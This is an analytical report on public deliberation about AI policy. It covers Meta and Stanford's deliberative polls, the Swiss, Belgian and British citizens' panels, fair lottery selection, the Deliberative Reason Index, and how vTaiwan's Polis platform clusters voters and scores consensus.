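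### The sponsor's agenda

Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many users of its products. The proposals covered twelve topics, all about how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should remind people that it is a machine or whether it may say things that some people find offensive. None addressed whether the law should require any of this, who should check that companies comply, or what should happen if they don't. Participants who wanted someone other than a company to set the rules had no proposal to support.

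Some of the wording also favoured one side. The proposals about past conversations included the phrase "the best user experience", and one about reading users' emotions included "the greatest potential support", but none mentioned a drawback. Participants turned against the secret use of past conversations despite the favourable wording, which makes their opposition more convincing. It is harder to interpret the support from 76% of Germans and 61% of Americans for chatbots that respond to emotional cues, as long as the user knows.

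The organisers had safeguards against bias. The briefing gave arguments on both sides, an outside advisory committee vetted it, and participants could question experts who disagreed with one another. However, the committee also supplied many of the experts. If its members all overlooked an objection, participants might not have heard it from either the briefing or the experts.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, defends working with companies. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), she argues that otherwise a few people inside each company make these decisions behind closed doors, and that a diverse group of participants will raise questions internal teams miss. She also writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to give companies reasons to consult the public. This is a fair defence of asking people about product design, but a legislator deciding whether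 to regulate chatbots would learn little from the answers, because the forum's questions did not include that choice.

### Why participants came to like AI more

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose during the forum in all four countries: from 78% to 82% in Brazil, 56% to 61% in Germany, 66% to 75% in Spain and 50% to 54% in the United States. Because Meta sponsored the forum, it is reasonable to suspect that the briefing was biased in favor of AI and contributed to the rise.

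Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, and the share rose in every one, by between 1 and 12 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten rises out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries, so the pattern is probably not luck. But Chang and colleagues give no control-group figures for this question, so we can't tell how much of the 2023 rise the event caused.

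A slanted briefing is only one possible cause, and other results from 2023 count against it, because a briefing that promoted chatbots would probably not have increased concern about them. Agreement that chatbots help people become more creative rose in all four countries, but so did agreement that they raise privacy concerns and replicate biases in their training data. On bias, American agreement rose from 57% to 69%.

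Familiarity seems a more likely explanation. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, so many had apparently tried one in the meantime. They may have found it more useful, or less alarming, than they expected. Participants also enjoyed the weekend, rating the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10 in every country, which may have made them view AI more favorably. Someone would have to run the same event with an industry critic in charge of the briefing to separate these causes from the sponsor's influence.

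Whatever the cause, the effect was smaller than the change in American opinion over the next two years. Only 38% of American participants in Meta's 2025 forum began with a positive view of AI's impact, compared with 50% in 2023. The share rose to 47% by the end of the 2025 forum, still below where the 2023 group had started.

### Distortions in small groups

Critics have long worried that discussion distorts opinions instead of improving them, and they describe three ways this could happen. In homogenisation, members of a group become more alike because they want to fit in. In polarisation, a group that leans one way ends up leaning further, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 is what happens when like-minded people talk to one another. In domination, the group moves towards the views of its more privileged members, such as men or the highly educated.

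Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for all three effects in 21 deliberative polls and found that none was strong or routine. Fishkin invented the method, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but there are good reasons why his groups might avoid Sunstein's problem. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so few groups contain only like-minded people. Participants also hear arguments from both sides and don't have to reach agreement. Evidence on deliberation in general is less reassuring. A 2023 review of eighty papers by Caluwaerts and colleagues, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found about as many reports of more polarisation as of less.

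Without a control group, one could easily overestimate how much the 2023 forum made participants' views more alike. In a reanalysis, Goyal and colleagues measured the spread (variance) of answers to 44 questions. It shrank on 40 of them among participants, but also on 43 in the control group, whose members had never met. The typical reduction was larger among participants, 9.3% against 5.8%, so discussion may have brought people slightly closer together. At Meta's 2022 forum, on virtual worlds, the spread grew on 28 of 71 questions among participants and on only 2 among controls. Discussion seems to narrow disagreement on some issues and widen it on others.

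They also checked whether participants changed places in the ranking from most sceptical to most supportive. If everyone moves one point towards "support", that ranking stays the same. They measured reshuffling with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares the ratings of every pair of participants before and after the event. It is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped, so it is 1 if nobody changed places and about 0 if the second ranking is unrelated to the first.

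The median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, meaning that about 66% of pairs kept their order after deliberation and 69% did so without it. The difference appeared on 41 of the 44 questions, so it is probably real, and Goyal and colleagues take it as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of following the group. But the difference is small, and tired participants who answered carelessly would also have lowered τ. More strikingly, nearly a third of the control group's pairs changed order with only the passage of time, much as one would expect from Zaller and Feldman's work on unstable answers.

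It is harder to tell whether some people dominate. Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a different event, a 2021 deliberation on political, climate and economic reforms with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. A language model scored each of 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) the proposal under discussion. When the average statement in a group was half a point more supportive, the group's opinion moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on the ten-point scale. On a typical proposal, 28% of members said nothing, and their opinions also moved, by about 0.6 points.

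This does not prove that speakers persuaded listeners, because the briefing may have persuaded both. But if speakers did persuade listeners even slightly, a participant's final view depends on who happened to be in her group, and the true margin of error for 393 Americans is wider than the usual formula gives.

Groups' opinions shifted more when speakers backed up their views. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the influence of well-reasoned arguments, but that overstates the finding, because the model gave high scores to statements that included "examples or anecdotes". A moving personal story would also have scored well. The researchers deliberately left out demographic information, so they could not test whether men or graduates had more influence than others. The 45-second limit and the queue probably stop anyone from taking up most of the speaking time, but participants can still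 defer to some speakers more than others, even when all have equal time.

### Later forums on agents and smart glasses

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, this time on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Around 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of about 1,000. Participants wanted to choose what an agent remembers about them and to know what it is doing on their behalf, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes similar preferences in a national deliberative poll, where letting users select and update an AI's memory settings gained more approval than any other proposal.

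In November 2025 the lab brought in Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal to join Meta in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing. Participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring users to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing them.

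Having six sponsors makes it harder for one company to steer the agenda towards its own product, but does less to stop the companies' shared interests from shaping it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the forum's two guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that people will use agents. The lab has planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

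In all of these forums, people accept far more once a proposal includes notice and control. In 2023, only 34% of American participants ended up in favour of chatbots using past conversations without telling the user. With notice the figure was 75%, and with notice and a delete button it was 78%. But if users have to approve every step an agent takes, they lose some of the time it is supposed to save, and participants did not have to say how much of that time they would give up. Someone in the group may raise this trade-off during deliberation, but stating it in the question would be more reliable.

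Meta's other forum that month, on glasses with built-in AI, did cover the role of government. Among 319 American participants, support for letting governments decide how people may use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%. This is weak evidence of a shift towards regulation, because the average rating barely changed (from 4.05 to 4.25, not significant) while "don't know" and missing answers fell from 11% to 3%. Support for having no rules at all fell from 36% to 24%, and the average rating for that option dropped by a full point.

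After discussion, 68% also agreed that people should decide for themselves, guided by social norms. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could approve of both individual choice and government rules. Some must have approved of more than one proposal, because support for the five proposals on public use adds up to 175%. A legislator would need to know which proposal participants would choose if they could have only one.

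The forum checked whether framing affected answers. Participants rated three proposals about what the glasses may record, then rated them again while imagining that, ten years on, most people wear such glasses. Support for recording only when the user says so was 86% at first and 83% in the imagined future. Support for glasses that determine automatically when to record was 16% both times. The imagined future made little difference to these ratings, though some participants may just have wanted to be consistent.

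### A poll on Colorado's AI Act

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab presented participants with Colorado's AI Act, a law passed in 2024. The act covered programs that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical treatment. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the lab's poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use such programs. The 2023 forum had left out these questions about rules.

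The Colorado sample had only 52 people. Even if YouGov-style volunteers were a random sample, its margin of error would be about 14 points, compared with 7 for the national group. The lab would have needed a gap of more than 15 points to be confident that Coloradans differed from Americans in general. A state legislator who wanted to know what her own voters would conclude after deliberation could have learned only whether a proposal was very popular or very unpopular.

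In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the changes. Companies that use these programs no longer have to assess their impact in advance or keep a written policy for managing the risks. The state's existing discrimination laws apply in place of a special duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Companies must still notify people before using such a program for an important decision, and anyone who gets a bad result can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Federal Trade Commission has suggested that it may conflict with federal law.

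The poll's findings on notice and correcting data are therefore still relevant to the law, while those on advance assessments concern a duty that Colorado has dropped. Advance checks are popular in surveys, and most of the University of Maryland's respondents favoured tests that were stricter than Colorado's old requirement that companies assess their own programs. The new law came out of negotiations in a group the governor had convened, with members from industry, consumer organisations, hospitals and schools. They had to trade some provisions for others. Participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals one at a time and never have to agree on a text, so the negotiators could not have learned from their ratings which compromise the public would accept.

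## Citizens' assemblies on AI

Members of a citizens' assembly have to agree on a text, so they do some of the bargaining that participants in a deliberative poll avoid. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends writing proposals on AI, some for politicians and some for society at large. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the process from the first letters to the final wording of the proposals.

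### From 7,000 letters to 20 proposals

The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses supplied by the Swiss statistical office, asking recipients to fill in a short online questionnaire about AI and say whether they could attend for four days. Of those invited, 734 answered and 177 (about 2.5%) volunteered. The organisers drew the 40 members from these volunteers.

On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works, what resources it needs and what Switzerland is doing in the field. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation and dependence on foreign technology. Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology policy association, spoke on the second day.

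The members narrowed their agenda in stages. Small groups proposed issues, the assembly voted, and by the end of the first weekend it had eight clusters of issues. On the third day, members merged or dropped some clusters, leaving five. A separate group for each of the five drafted its objectives and proposals. On the last day, the whole assembly debated the drafts, voted where it had to choose between them, and watched the final wording being written on a large screen.

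Members asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit companies' practices, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a certified label for works made by humans, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people keep meeting in person.

The organisers' questionnaire offered six priorities for Switzerland, which did not include copyright or social life, and few pollsters would have thought to list the scouts in a question about AI policy. Members of an assembly can add options that the organisers overlooked, which survey respondents usually can't do.

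The assembly's priorities also differed from the survey's. Respondents gave 21% of their choices to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 9% to protecting workers. Assembly members made work one of their five issues but raised control mainly in the preamble, which calls for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. Discussion may have changed their minds, or the 40 members may have differed from other respondents from the start. All the members had answered the questionnaire, so the organisers could check, but they did not publish the members' answers separately.

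The proposals are specific about institutions, but members did not say how much the new office or the extra research funding should cost, or what the government should cut to pay for them. The organisers published no vote counts, so a reader cannot tell a unanimous proposal from one that barely passed. In the exit survey, 39 members gave the final report an average of 10.4 out of 11, but they were rating the report as a whole rather than each proposal.

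### The two-stage lottery

Most assemblies choose their members in two stages. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, then draw a panel at random from those who volunteer. Since some groups volunteer more readily than others, the second draw has to meet quotas, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.

Quotas make the lottery less equal. If few people without degrees volunteer, each of them needs a higher chance of selection than a graduate. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) set out to keep these chances as equal as the quotas allow.

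Suppose ten people volunteer for a panel of two. Four are young graduates and four are older non-graduates. The other two are Ruth, an older graduate, and Tom, a young non-graduate. The panel must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one young and one older person. Any young graduate can serve with any older non-graduate, which makes 16 possible panels. Ruth can serve only with Tom, which makes one more. If the organisers pick one of the 17 panels at random, Ruth and Tom each have a 1 in 17 chance (6%) of serving, while everyone else has a 4 in 17 chance (24%).

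The organisers can do better by making some panels more likely to be chosen than others. If they give Ruth and Tom's panel a 20% chance and every other panel a 5% chance, all ten volunteers have a 20% chance of being chosen, because each of the other eight belongs to four of the 5% panels.

Organisers often can't give everyone an equal chance of selection. If three of the older non-graduates withdraw, the fourth has to serve whenever a young graduate does. The organisers can still guarantee everyone at least a 20% chance, but only by giving that one person an 80% chance.

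The algorithm, called LEXIMIN, makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A real pool has too many possible panels to list, so it starts with a few and works out the fairest odds among them. It then adds whichever panel would improve fairness most, and repeats this until no other panel would help. The organisers draw one panel using the final odds.

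Flanigan and her co-authors compared LEXIMIN with an older method on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older method gave the least likely volunteer at most a 0.03% chance, and LEXIMIN raised the minimum to 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, LEXIMIN's lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what an equal lottery would have given.

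The Swiss organisers used a different weighted draw. Their 177 volunteers had an average chance of about 23% of being selected, but the organisers did not publish the lowest chance. More than 97% of the people invited did not volunteer, and no selection algorithm can give them a chance of being selected.

### What quotas cannot correct

Quotas can work well for the traits they cover. In Switzerland, 49% of volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents, and the draw brought the share down to 37.5% among members. The draw was less successful with the political right. People who placed themselves at 8 or above on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right) made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of members (three people).

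But quotas, like the weighting at Meta's forum, cannot correct for traits they leave out. The Swiss organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt unfamiliar with AI. Of those who replied, 87% had used an AI tool. The members were also unusually regular voters, another trait the quotas did not cover.

Separate quotas for age and education do not guarantee the right combinations of the two either. In the toy example, 16 of the 17 permitted panels have no young non-graduate, although each contains a young person and a non-graduate.

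A quota for attitudes to AI would help. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) tried to match the earlier views of jurors in two British citizens' juries on automated decisions to those of 2,074 adults in a national survey. The match was fairly close, with 64% of both groups uncomfortable with fully automated decisions. The Swiss questionnaire asked how people felt about AI in general, so its organisers could have tried the same, though they would still have needed to estimate the views of people who never replied.

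Sending more invitations to groups that rarely volunteer only partly corrects their underrepresentation. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes an assembly of 60 citizens that the Belgian government convened for three weekends in 2024 to discuss the future of AI in Europe. The organisers sent 16,200 invitations, half of them to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, and 1,170 people (7%) enrolled. They wanted 22% of members to have no more than a lower secondary education, but only 10 of the 60 (17%) did. They also reserved about a third of the places for people under 25, so the assembly would not have mirrored the Belgian population even if they had met every target.

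### Experts and facilitators

EPFL organised the Swiss assembly, helped fund it and supplied its main speaker. The members then recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL had helped build, among the examples. In the exit survey they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can often tell when a speaker is pushing a view but find it much harder to notice a missing argument. However, the members may have needed little persuading, since 57% of respondents to the earlier survey already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly.

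Outside observers found more serious problems in Belgium. Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that members received no briefing at the start and learned about AI mainly from demonstrations of 15 applications. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or from groups that campaign on data rights. A moderator also cut off a member who asked why a discussion of AI in warfare had left out Israel's use of it.

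The organisers told Petit and Oleart that they were worried by how critical of AI the members were early on, and that they had changed the speakers for the final weekend to "re-balance" this. Over the three weekends, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. These changes are much larger than those at Meta's forum. The organisers described them as proof that citizens' panels transform attitudes. But without a control group or a second set of speakers, nobody can separate the effect of discussion from that of the choice of experts.

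Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was "citizenwashing", meaning it gave a democratic appearance to policies that suit large technology companies. Their evidence about the speakers is troubling, but the conclusion goes too far. The members warned that monopolies in AI endanger democracy and suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining, ideas the technology industry is unlikely to favour.

The Belgian panel approved its nine messages almost unanimously, but members were asked only whether they agreed to include each message in the report. A member could say yes out of respect for another group's work while doubting the message itself. One member abstained on a message he agreed with because he felt he had hardly been able to join the debate.

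### Whether preferences fit reasons

One way to judge the quality of a discussion is to check whether members' preferences fit their reasons. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) do this with their Deliberative Reason Index in *How Deliberation Happens*. Before and after an assembly, members rate typically 20 to 40 considerations, such as "companies can't be trusted to test their own products", and rank a few policy options.

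For each pair of members, the researchers then calculate two rank correlations, one for the considerations and one for the policies. A correlation of 1 means that both people put everything in the same order, and −1 means that their orders are opposite. If two people see an issue in much the same way, they should want similar policies, and if they see it differently, their policies should differ too. Here is an invented example with three members:

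| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Carl | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carl | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The index is 1 minus twice the average gap:

DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ|r − q|

Here n is the number of pairs, r is a pair's agreement on considerations and q is its agreement on policies. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) explains that the formula ignores the sign of each gap because positive and negative gaps would otherwise cancel out. In the example the average gap is 0.2, so the index is 0.6, where 1 is a perfect score.

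Ana and Carl disagree about most things but barely lower the score, because they disagree about as much over policy as over the issue itself. An assembly can therefore score well without reaching a consensus. Ben and Carl lower the score more because they see the issue differently yet rank the policies slightly alike, so at least one of them may not have worked out which policy his reasons support.

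Niemeyer and colleagues studied 19 deliberative forums on subjects other than AI and found that the index rose during deliberation in the vast majority of them. The rise depended most on group building, in which members get to know one another and agree on how to conduct the discussion, and this mattered particularly for complex topics. Without group building, the prospect of directly influencing policy may have made reasoning on complex topics worse.

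The Swiss organisers did a lot of group building, and their team included Francesco Veri, who helped develop the index. However, their final report gives no index score, so it is not evidence that the members' reasoning improved.

A high score would not rule out a slanted briefing, because members who never hear an objection can still form consistent preferences. The score also depends on the list of statements, which *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) warns must cover every participant's considerations and preferences. If Carl's main reason is missing from the list, his preferences may look inconsistent when they are not.

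### A second panel on the same question

The best direct evidence on whether a second panel would agree with the first comes from the two British juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. Both juries heard the same experts, read the same materials and had the same facilitators.

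Jurors considered four uses of AI and chose between three systems for each. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B gave a partial explanation and matched the expert. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
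| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The two juries voted similarly on three of the four uses. But on job applicants, Manchester's jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B. If all the jurors had voted independently, a difference this large in support for System B would occur by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison, and about 7% of the time in at least one of four. The difference could be due to chance, or Coventry's jurors may have persuaded one another.

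An employer who had consulted only the Coventry panel would have concluded that the public clearly wanted System B. The lopsided votes on healthcare were much safer to rely on. A second panel is therefore most useful when the first is divided or its members seem to have settled on a compromise.

These juries only partly tested whether the results were repeatable. Most jurors had answered an advertisement on a job website rather than a random invitation. Because both juries heard the same experts, any slant in the evidence would have affected both. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may have influenced the results. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, who would be directly affected by an AI system's decisions. On recruitment, however, they heard from agency staff, who would use the system, but not from a rejected applicant.

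Panels in different countries provide weaker evidence, because their questions and experts also differed. They tend to agree on broad principles. The Belgian panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and the Swiss panel called AI a "good servant, bad master". A jury of 24 people in Ireland concluded that AI in healthcare should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, thought that many of the Belgian messages resembled the findings of Britain's People's Panel on AI, which his own organisation had held in November 2023. But hardly anyone would argue against these principles, so a legislator learns little from the panels' agreement on them.

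The more specific proposals are a better test of agreement, and the Belgian and Swiss panels agreed on them only in part. Both suggested that businesses that replace workers with AI should help pay for the consequences. Both also worried about artists, but the Belgians suggested labelling works made by AI and crediting the artists the AI drew on, while the Swiss wanted a label for works made by humans. The two labels would put the burden of proof on different people. A government could reasonably infer that informed citizens want protection for artists, but not which label they would choose.

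Disagreement between panels matters more if a panel's decision binds everyone else. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly chosen people would decide on the public's behalf whether, for example, a company may use its data to train AI. If a Manchester panel would say yes and a Coventry panel no, the public's consent would depend on which panel heard the company's request.

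### What forty people can contribute

A panel of 40 is a poor way to measure how many people support a rule. Even if everyone invited had agreed to attend, the margin of error would be about 15 points. A panel is more useful for working out what a rule should contain, because members have time to do this, especially if officials help them. The permanent citizens' assembly in Paris wrote a bill on homelessness that the city council adopted in July 2024. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, Chwalisz describes how members, politicians and civil servants met three times to turn 43 ideas into 20 measures. They checked what the city was already doing, which ideas they could combine and what would work in practice. Chwalisz runs an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, but the council's vote is good evidence that the text was usable.

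The assemblies on AI had less of this help. The Belgian organisers asked for broad visions instead of recommendations, partly because they feared technical advice would soon be outdated. The Swiss members wrote recommendations, but did not work through the cost and feasibility of each one with the officials who would have to carry it out.

Officials could also make up for a panel's small size by putting its proposals to a larger sample. In Switzerland, 694 people had answered the first questionnaire without becoming members. A second questionnaire could have asked them about the levy on AI providers and the label for human-made works, giving the likely cost of each and the best arguments against it. They too had chosen to reply to a letter about AI, but they outnumbered the members 17 to 1 and had not spent four days with EPFL's experts.

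## vTaiwan and the Polis voting platform

vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, collects opinions online from anyone who wants to take part, and only then brings a smaller group together to discuss them. It grew out of the Sunflower Movement, the mass protests of 2014. That December, a government minister asked a gathering of volunteer programmers for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy, according to Participedia, a reference site on public participation. The volunteers, from a community called g0v ("gov zero"), built it.

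### From proposal to government response

vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) describes four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Volunteers and the responsible ministry first define the issue and publish background material, then invite the people affected and open a vote on Polis. In the reflection stage, officials and experts respond to the results in live-streamed meetings, and stakeholders discuss them face to face. Under the original arrangement, the government promised to act on each point of agreement or explain why it could not yet do so. This promise mattered as much as the software because it required ministries to answer even the points they disliked.

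### The 2015 vote on Uber

In 2015, drivers for Uber's UberX service in Taiwan were carrying passengers in private cars without taxi licences. Audrey Tang, who helped build vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, said that vTaiwan's earlier procedure, which relied on all domestic stakeholders joining a working group, did not work for Uber. The organisers invited Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and the general public to vote on Polis for a month. They asked whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car rental companies.

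*Sorting a Public?*, by Moats and Tseng, reports 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. *Polis*, a 2021 paper by the software's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, reports that only about 100 people submitted statements. Moderators removed half of the statements, and the software excluded anyone who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 people.

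Polis divided these people into supporters and opponents of Uber. Both groups wanted UberX drivers to have liability insurance that covered their passengers. They also agreed that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve taxi services. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* puts support for that statement at 95%. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, the points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August. Tang later summarised the consensus as requiring Uber to pay taxes, display registration prominently and provide proof of insurance.

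The transport ministry revised several clauses of its rules, but the dispute continued for years. In March 2019, Uber was still asking the ministry to reconsider proposed changes. Tang says that Uber eventually became a registered taxi fleet, and that ordinary taxis no longer had to be yellow and could charge more when demand was high.

The vote gave the ministry useful evidence that even Uber's supporters accepted an insurance requirement. But a government might well have required insurance and taxes without a vote. The two groups also still disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, which was much closer to the question the organisers had asked.

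### How Polis groups voters

Polis shows participants one statement at a time, and they cannot reply to it except by writing a statement of their own.

Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If six people agree and two disagree, the average is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5, and everyone who has not voted gets 0.5.

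Polis then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of statements that best separates the participants, then the combination that best captures the remaining differences. Each person's scores on these two combinations determine their position on the map, so people who voted alike appear close together. In the Uber vote, the first dimension (for or against Uber) captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second (attitudes to regulation) captured 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of the variation.

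People who cast few votes land near the centre, because the software fills in their missing votes with averages. To correct for this, it multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/c), where C is the number of statements and c is the number the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction.

Polis forms groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups. It does not test whether everyone belongs to a single group.

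### What the consensus score measures

Polis scores each statement by its support in every group. Small and colleagues call this "group-aware consensus" and calculate it as a product over the groups:

score = Π (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2)

Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Because of the added 1 and 2, a group that has not voted on the statement gets a neutral value of ½.

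Suppose there is a group of 80 voters and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 8 | 80% | 73/82 × 9/22 = 0.36 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 = 0.54 |

Statement B ranks higher even though fewer people support it, as in Revel and Pénigaud's example of Democrats and Republicans. Apart from the small correction, the score is the chance that two people picked at random, one from each group, would both agree. The group of 20 counts as much as the group of 80, so the score would fall almost four times as much if a member of the smaller group turned against B as it would if a member of the larger group did.

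The score therefore measures acceptance across the groups that the software found among the participants. A negotiator who needs both sides to accept a deal should prefer B. But the score misses one kind of common ground, because a statement that everyone rejects scores close to zero.

### Who votes

Participants in a Polis vote choose to take part, and the organisers of the Uber vote recruited them through stakeholder groups and social media, including paid Facebook posts, so the results cannot show what share of Taiwanese people supported Uber. Over the month, Uber's supporters overtook its opponents as the larger of the two groups, perhaps only because different people had joined.

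According to the original Chinese page for the vote, *UberX 自用車載客*, the system was meant to find diverse groups and the opinions they shared. The organisers did not promise to measure how many people held each view. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach "voices in the room", meaning that a consultation on Uber needs drivers from both sides, passengers and policymakers, but does not need them in proportion to their numbers.

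This is a good defence, and the formula supports it. If Uber's supporters had recruited ten times as many like-minded voters and the groups had stayed the same, the scores would hardly have changed. But people who never log on cannot form a group, so their objections cannot lower any score. Small and colleagues also weaken the defence by writing that recruitment stopped once participation was sufficient for "gauging public sentiment", with numbers at or above those of many opinion polls. The number of volunteers cannot justify that claim, as the far larger online game Moral Machine shows.

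### Who writes the statements, and who sees them

Before the Uber vote opened to the public, a moderator entered ten "seed statements" to give the first participants something to vote on. Some described the voter ("I am a Taxi driver") and others introduced subjects such as insurance and tax. The organisers therefore helped to put insurance on the agenda, and it later became a main point of agreement.

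Moderators also rewrote or deleted statements while people were voting. When a participant wrote that Uber was a matchmaking platform in the IT industry, the moderator added a statement that Uber was a service business. Four of the deleted statements accused the government of failing to enforce its laws or complained about the lack of insurance, though Moats and Tseng think the moderator may have removed them for being too long.

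Small and colleagues reply that participants can add whatever the organisers missed, and that moderators removed statements only if they were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. They concede that Polis depends on "benevolent moderators". In a later consultation on AI, Devine and colleagues logged every moderation decision, so outsiders can at least check for bias.

Polis voters can add statements, but if none do, the vote is in practice a questionnaire with fixed items. This apparently happened in March 2026, when people at a conference in Oxford voted on 20 statements about everyday uses of AI. All 20 appeared on the first day, and *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026), an analysis of the exported votes, labels only one participant as a "comment author". That person passed on every statement.

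The software also influences which statements people see. It is more likely to show statements that are new, that many people agree with or that help to separate the groups, and less likely to show those that many people pass on. Other things being equal, a statement with no votes is about 20 times as likely to come up next as one with 15 votes, and a statement with 80% agreement is four times as likely as one with 40%. An unpopular proposal will therefore collect fewer votes, so its result will be less certain.

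The defence of this weighting is that participants have limited time and new ideas need a chance to be seen. The weights are also the same for every voter, so the software does not steer statements towards people likely to agree with them. Early participants still miss later statements unless they return. The developers added the weighting after 2015, so it cannot have affected the Uber result.

### Missing votes and shifting groups

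The final analysis of the Uber consultation covered 1,238 people and 98 statements, but people cast at most 39% of the possible votes. The software filled in the missing votes with averages. This affects how Polis groups people, but the consensus score counts only real votes. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc" and hope to replace it with a better method.

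The Oxford vote's table had fewer gaps, but far fewer people took part. Its 62 participants cast 671 of 1,240 possible votes (54%). Only 21 people voted on all 20 statements, and nine voted on one. Twenty-five people cast fewer than the seven votes that the developers' paper requires, yet 17 of them appear in a group in the exported data.

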